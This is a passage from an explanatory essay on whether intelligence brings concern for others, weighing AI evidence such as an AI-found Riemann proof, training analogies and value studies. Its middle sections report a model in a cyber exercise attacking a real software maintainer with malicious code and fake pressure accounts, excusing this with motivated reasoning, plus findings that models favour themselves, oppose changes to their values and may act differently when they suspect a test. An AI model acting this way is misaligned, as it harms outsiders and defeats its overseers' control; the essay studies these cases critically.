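On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, and released it as about 17 million lines of code in a proof-checking language. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

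VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results that AI systems helped to produce within the same ten days as the proof. The mathematical results included proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and solutions to a series of problems in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system on a laptop. The physics results included a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed way to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points.

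AI leads in finding proofs, but according to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. It is hard to tell how much this division reflects a weakness in the AI systems rather than what people have asked them to do.

Deutsch considers choosing the question the most important part. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 meeting at which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested to him that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agrees that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, provided the model could also explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Fourteen months after the meeting,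 there was a candidate framework for quantum gravity, but humans were still choosing which problems to work on.

Other critics have objected to calling the new results proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They are right that mathematicians want insight, since knowing that a theorem is true is less satisfying than seeing why. But as a test of intelligence, this standard depends too much on what humans can understand. If aliens proved a theorem by reasoning that no human could follow, that would not be evidence that the aliens were less intelligent than we are.

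*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes another researcher's objection that AI has no genuine creativity because no AI has independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Hardly any humans have come up with such a question either, so the same test would deny genuine creativity to nearly all of them.

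Pinker thinks intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at certain problems in certain environments, and he doubts that a system designed for conversation is the right one to drive a car. If he is right, we can say who is better at proving theorems or choosing research questions, but the phrase "the most intelligent beings known" may not refer to anyone in particular.

A defender could save premise 1 by limiting it to evolved beings, among whom humans still have no known rival. But the defender would then need a further reason to apply the argument to machines. If the premise keeps its original wording, AI systems count as examples, and their values become part of the evidence.

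## Do conclusions about evolved minds carry over to AI?

Step 6 of the argument from the human case takes the conclusion that evolved species usually come to care about others as they become intelligent, and extends it to minds of other origins. A language model, however, has no parents and has never needed a neighbour's help to survive. Its developers adjusted billions of numbers until it predicted text well, then adjusted them again until people liked its answers. Whether this process leads to the same values depends on which part of human history it resembles, and researchers have drawn opposite lessons from that history.

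### Evolution or childhood

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured only leaving copies of one's genes, but it produced people who want friends, sugar and sex. These desires helped our ancestors reproduce, but people kept them after inventing contraception, and hardly anyone tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for being helpful might get an AI with a different goal that went together with helpfulness during training. Perhaps nobody would notice until the AI gained new options, as people did when they invented contraception.

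Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, think AI training is better compared to what one person learns in a lifetime than to evolution. A child's brain has circuits that respond to sweetness, pain and company, and these circuits strengthen the thoughts that led to a reward. A girl who grows up with an affectionate dog will probably care about dogs, and Pope doesn't expect her to wipe them out if she later becomes enormously powerful. She also doesn't end up caring only about the reward signal. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved.

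| | Comparison with evolution | Comparison with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| Reward | Leaving more descendants | Signals from the brain's reward circuits |
| Trained system | The human species | An adult |
| Resulting values | Friendship, sugar, sex without children | Love of particular people, animals and activities |
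| Prediction for AI | It may want something quite different from what training rewarded | Its values will be recognisably related to what training rewarded |

Pope prefers the second comparison mainly because evolution could not adjust anyone's values directly. It changed genes, which influenced how brains learn, and that learning produced values. AI training changes the network itself, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. Evolution also could not make our ancestors want genetic success, because none of them had the idea of a gene, and selection can only favour differences that already exist. Kindness, by contrast, comes up constantly in the text that language models learn from, so training could lead a model to value it. Pope once gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in predicting AI values and evolution about 4 percent, and later moved much of the weight to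 experiments on AI systems.

These are good reasons to distrust the evolutionary comparison, but the comparison with childhood also has a gap. A reader asked Pope about an imaginary snake as clever as a human that grew up in human society. He answered that it would probably learn to value very different things because it would have different reward circuits. An AI is more like the snake than the child in this respect, because its developers choose what to reward and nobody understands the human circuits well enough to copy them.

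Turner treats this as a research problem. Some people care deeply about much weaker beings, such as their pets. Engineers who worked out how this happens might be able to build it into a machine without repeating evolution, just as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without re-evolving birds. If they succeeded, though, the machine's kindness would come from the mechanism they had copied, and its intelligence would not need to produce it.

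Another reader objected that human values are by definition whatever humans learn to value, so it is trivial that human learning produces them. Premise 2 was empty for the same reason until "humanlike" had a definite meaning. Childhood produces concern for weaker beings in general much less reliably, as the number of farmed pigs suggests. Pope also points out that we can learn from billions of people but from only one case of human evolution. However, all those people have human reward circuits.

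### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models already have many human values because they learned from human writing. He explains that living things value anything at all because they die unless they keep taking in food and rebuilding their parts. Natural selection therefore gave animals quick ways to tell good from bad. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, can avoid poison without having to be poisoned first. Competition for food and mates also gave many animals a drive to dominate others.

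A language model has no such evolutionary history. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. Users supply its goals, and developers keep the versions that users find helpful. Heylighen therefore expects AI to flatter people and sees no motive for it to conquer them.

In his account, a model acquires values along with knowledge. It learns which words are likely to come next, and most authors write things their readers find acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". He thinks the same holds for plans. A model that designs a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

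Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for any real intelligence. With about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88, which is far too many to examine. The real world offers even more possibilities, and an intelligent being has to ignore almost all of them. Heylighen thinks it uses a broad set of values to decide which ones matter, and that a mind devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed.

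Chess is an awkward example for him. Programs beat every human player without examining every possible game, because they have good estimates of which positions lead to a win. Their only standard for what is relevant is whether it helps them win. So an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it can do this without caring about anyone's welfare.

His account of text also gives some reason for concern, because human writing is full of ambition, revenge and the fear of death. If models absorb values along with knowledge, they could pick up something like a wish to survive from stories about people who have one, even though they never evolved it.

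### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

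Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, the model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The team edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it attacked when the team let it continue. It still attacked in every run after 16 edits. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

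The team's suspicion that Mythos 5 was trying to finish its assigned task fits Heylighen's account, because that goal came from outside. But Heylighen also expects a model's absorbed values to rule out harmful steps along the way, and here they did not. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong and still carry it out. His example about killing innocent people tests what a model says, which can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task. He accepts that a model might choose unethical means, such as blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job, but expects developers to train this out.

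Mythos 5 often excused its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons for thinking so. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The team compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. People do it too, so an AI system can be humanlike in undesirable ways.

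The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3 percent. Two models never did. The large difference between the two Mythos versions is hard to explain by intelligence. Better training may have caused it, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they might behave worse when they think nobody is checking. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

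An AI system can also have a clean record for reasons that have little to do with its values. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its main stated reason for stopping was practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8 mostly cited the same reason when they stopped. If a system holds back only because an attack is difficult, becoming more intelligent removes its reason to hold back.

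### If AI systems competed with each other

Heylighen's reassurance depends on people choosing which AI systems survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, considers AI systems that compete with one another and redesign themselves. It accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality and that a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips is possible, but argues that such a mind would probably lose the competition.

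The argument is that keeping a narrow goal puts a mind at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser has to learn physics, economics and strategy like its rivals, but it also has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its picture of the world changes. It has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake avoids these burdens. Over many rounds of competition, the winners would be minds for which a useful means had become a final goal. According to the essay, something similar happened in humans, whose urge to explore the next valley eventually led them to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

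Suppose the narrow goal slows a system's growth, so that a rival that started out equal gains 1 percent on it in each round. After 10 rounds, the rival would be about 10 percent larger, which might not matter. After 1,000 rounds, it would be about 21,000 times as large. So even a tiny disadvantage would be decisive if the competition lasted long enough, but not if one system won early and stopped the others from growing.

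The essay calls the possibility of an early winner "the real crux". It argues that even a sole ruler would have to keep thinking hard to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. This gives the ruler a reason to stay intelligent but little reason to change its final goal, since a paperclip maximiser could do all that thinking for the sake of paperclips. A commenter on the essay adds that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If programs are easy to copy, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones might beat a few brilliant ones.

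If the essay is right, competition would make intelligence a shared value among intelligent machines. They would have no particular reason to be kind. The essay names several results that would count against it, including a finding that self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they started with.

### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals of this sort in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders.

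They then tested whether a single set of scores could predict a model's choices. In their method, each outcome *x* has an average score *μ*ₓ and a spread *σ*ₓ, because a model may choose differently when asked again. The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

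The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random answers would produce a circular preference in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

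Preferences can be consistent without being kind, as a sadist's can be. Some of GPT-4o's preferences were disturbing. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The ratio of ten to one may exaggerate the bias. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, so multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds 2.3*a* to the value. If a model's answers depend only slightly on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a mild preference for one country over another produces a large ratio. The finding may therefore reflect the model's poor sense of numbers as much as its attitude to Americans.

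Other results were more mixed. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Models had a moderate preference for gaining power without force, which did not change with size. But larger models were more opposed to having their own values changed.

These results give some evidence against both of the preceding arguments. Heylighen says that language models have no drives of their own, yet GPT-4o's choices favoured itself. It might have been imitating characters in human writing, who usually put themselves first, but a model that acted on the imitation would be just as hard to control. The essay on competition suggests that more capable minds will want power more and hold their original goals less firmly, but the larger models did neither. However, they had not been competing or redesigning themselves, so this is only a weak test. The Mythos 5 experiments are also a reason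 to be cautious about predicting any model's conduct from its answers to questions.

### Whether models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of larger models were more alike, even when different companies had made them. The team suspects this is because the models learned from much of the same text, though a defender of step 6 could take it as a sign that minds reach the same values as they become more intelligent.

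*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with people on moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Larger models came closer to human judgements, but slowly. Distance from the human answers was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer. Size explained only half of the variation.

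Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern: models' answers to a moral questionnaire differed from one another and from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements rest on several foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

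The studies addressed different questions, so they could all be right. They also measured agreement differently. Suppose a typical person rates fairness 4 out of 5 and loyalty 3, while a model rates them 5 and 1. Both rank fairness higher, so Mazeika and colleagues' measure, which compares the overall pattern of preferences, would count them as fairly similar, even though their ratings are quite far apart. A more capable model could easily come to rank values as people usually do but rate them more extremely.

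Agreement between models would not necessarily mean agreement with humanity. *Growth First, Care Second* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may poorly represent the values of cultures with little online text, and that this contributes to convergence. Models that agreed for this reason would share the values of the people who write the most online.

### Why AI is not a second example

If one of today's intelligent machines cares about strangers, that adds very little to the argument from the human case, which needs a second example independent of the first. Today's machines did not arrive at their values separately from us. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training. People select the data, supply the preferences the system learns from, audit the finished system and oversee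 it in use.

In the earlier example, one fair species raised the odds that 90 percent of intelligent species care about strangers, rather than 10 percent, from even to 9 to 1. A second species that had evolved separately would raise them to 81 to 1. Suppose the second example is instead a language model. Because it learned from human writing and human approval, it might have a 95 percent chance of showing concern for strangers if intelligence tends to bring such concern, and 90 percent if it does not. Seeing that concern would then raise the odds only from 9 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. These figures are invented, but any figures that reflect how much the model copies from humans will give a similar result.

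On the same assumptions, a failure is more informative than a success. The chance that the model lacks concern for strangers would be 5 percent if intelligence tends to bring such concern and 10 percent if it does not, so a failure would halve the odds in favour of that tendency, to 4.5 to 1. Mythos 5's attack should count for less than this, however. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on indirect evidence, that the model's training favoured completing tasks, which could have produced the attack whatever effect intelligence has on values in general.

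Adding more language models provides very little extra evidence about the values of intelligent beings. Ten models from ten companies count as far fewer than ten independent examples, because they are trained on mostly the same text and their developers all want customers to like them. Similarly, eight billion people count as far fewer than eight billion independent examples, because they share one ancestry.

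### What an independent test would need

A proper test would need minds that became intelligent without human text and without people rewarding them for being pleasant. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, comes close, but these games gave it no way to help anyone. The test would also need a much richer world, perhaps simulated, where the learners could help others but their rewards did not include anyone else's welfare.

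It would also have to separate intelligence from social life, which always came together in human history. Researchers could raise some learners alone and others in groups that had to cooperate, with more and less intelligent learners in each condition. If concern for others appeared only in the groups, and was no stronger among their more intelligent members, social life would explain it better than intelligence. If concern for others also grew with intelligence among the solitary learners, that would be the best evidence yet for premise 4.

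The researchers would have to choose the trait before looking at the results, such as helping a stranger who could never repay the favor, and report every run, including those that produced nothing attractive. They would have to watch what the learners did when helping meant giving something up and nobody seemed to be checking, since Mythos 5's answers did not predict its actions. A moderate number of separate runs would be informative. If none of 20 solitary learners ever helped a stranger, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of such learners would.

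Even this test would not be completely free of human influence, because people would design the simulated world, and a world that always rewarded generosity would produce generous learners. Using several worlds built by different teams would reduce this problem. Nobody yet knows how to raise a mind of human-level intelligence this way, and trying could be dangerous, since the experiment is interesting only if it might produce an intelligent being that cares about no one.

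A more modest experiment would use language models. Developers could remove as much moral discussion as possible from the training text, skip the stage that rewards pleasant answers, and train models of several sizes on what remained. The remaining stories and news reports would still convey many human values, so kindness in these models would be weak evidence that intelligence had produced it. But if the larger models were no kinder than the smaller ones, it would be harder to believe that intelligence leads to kindness without moral training.
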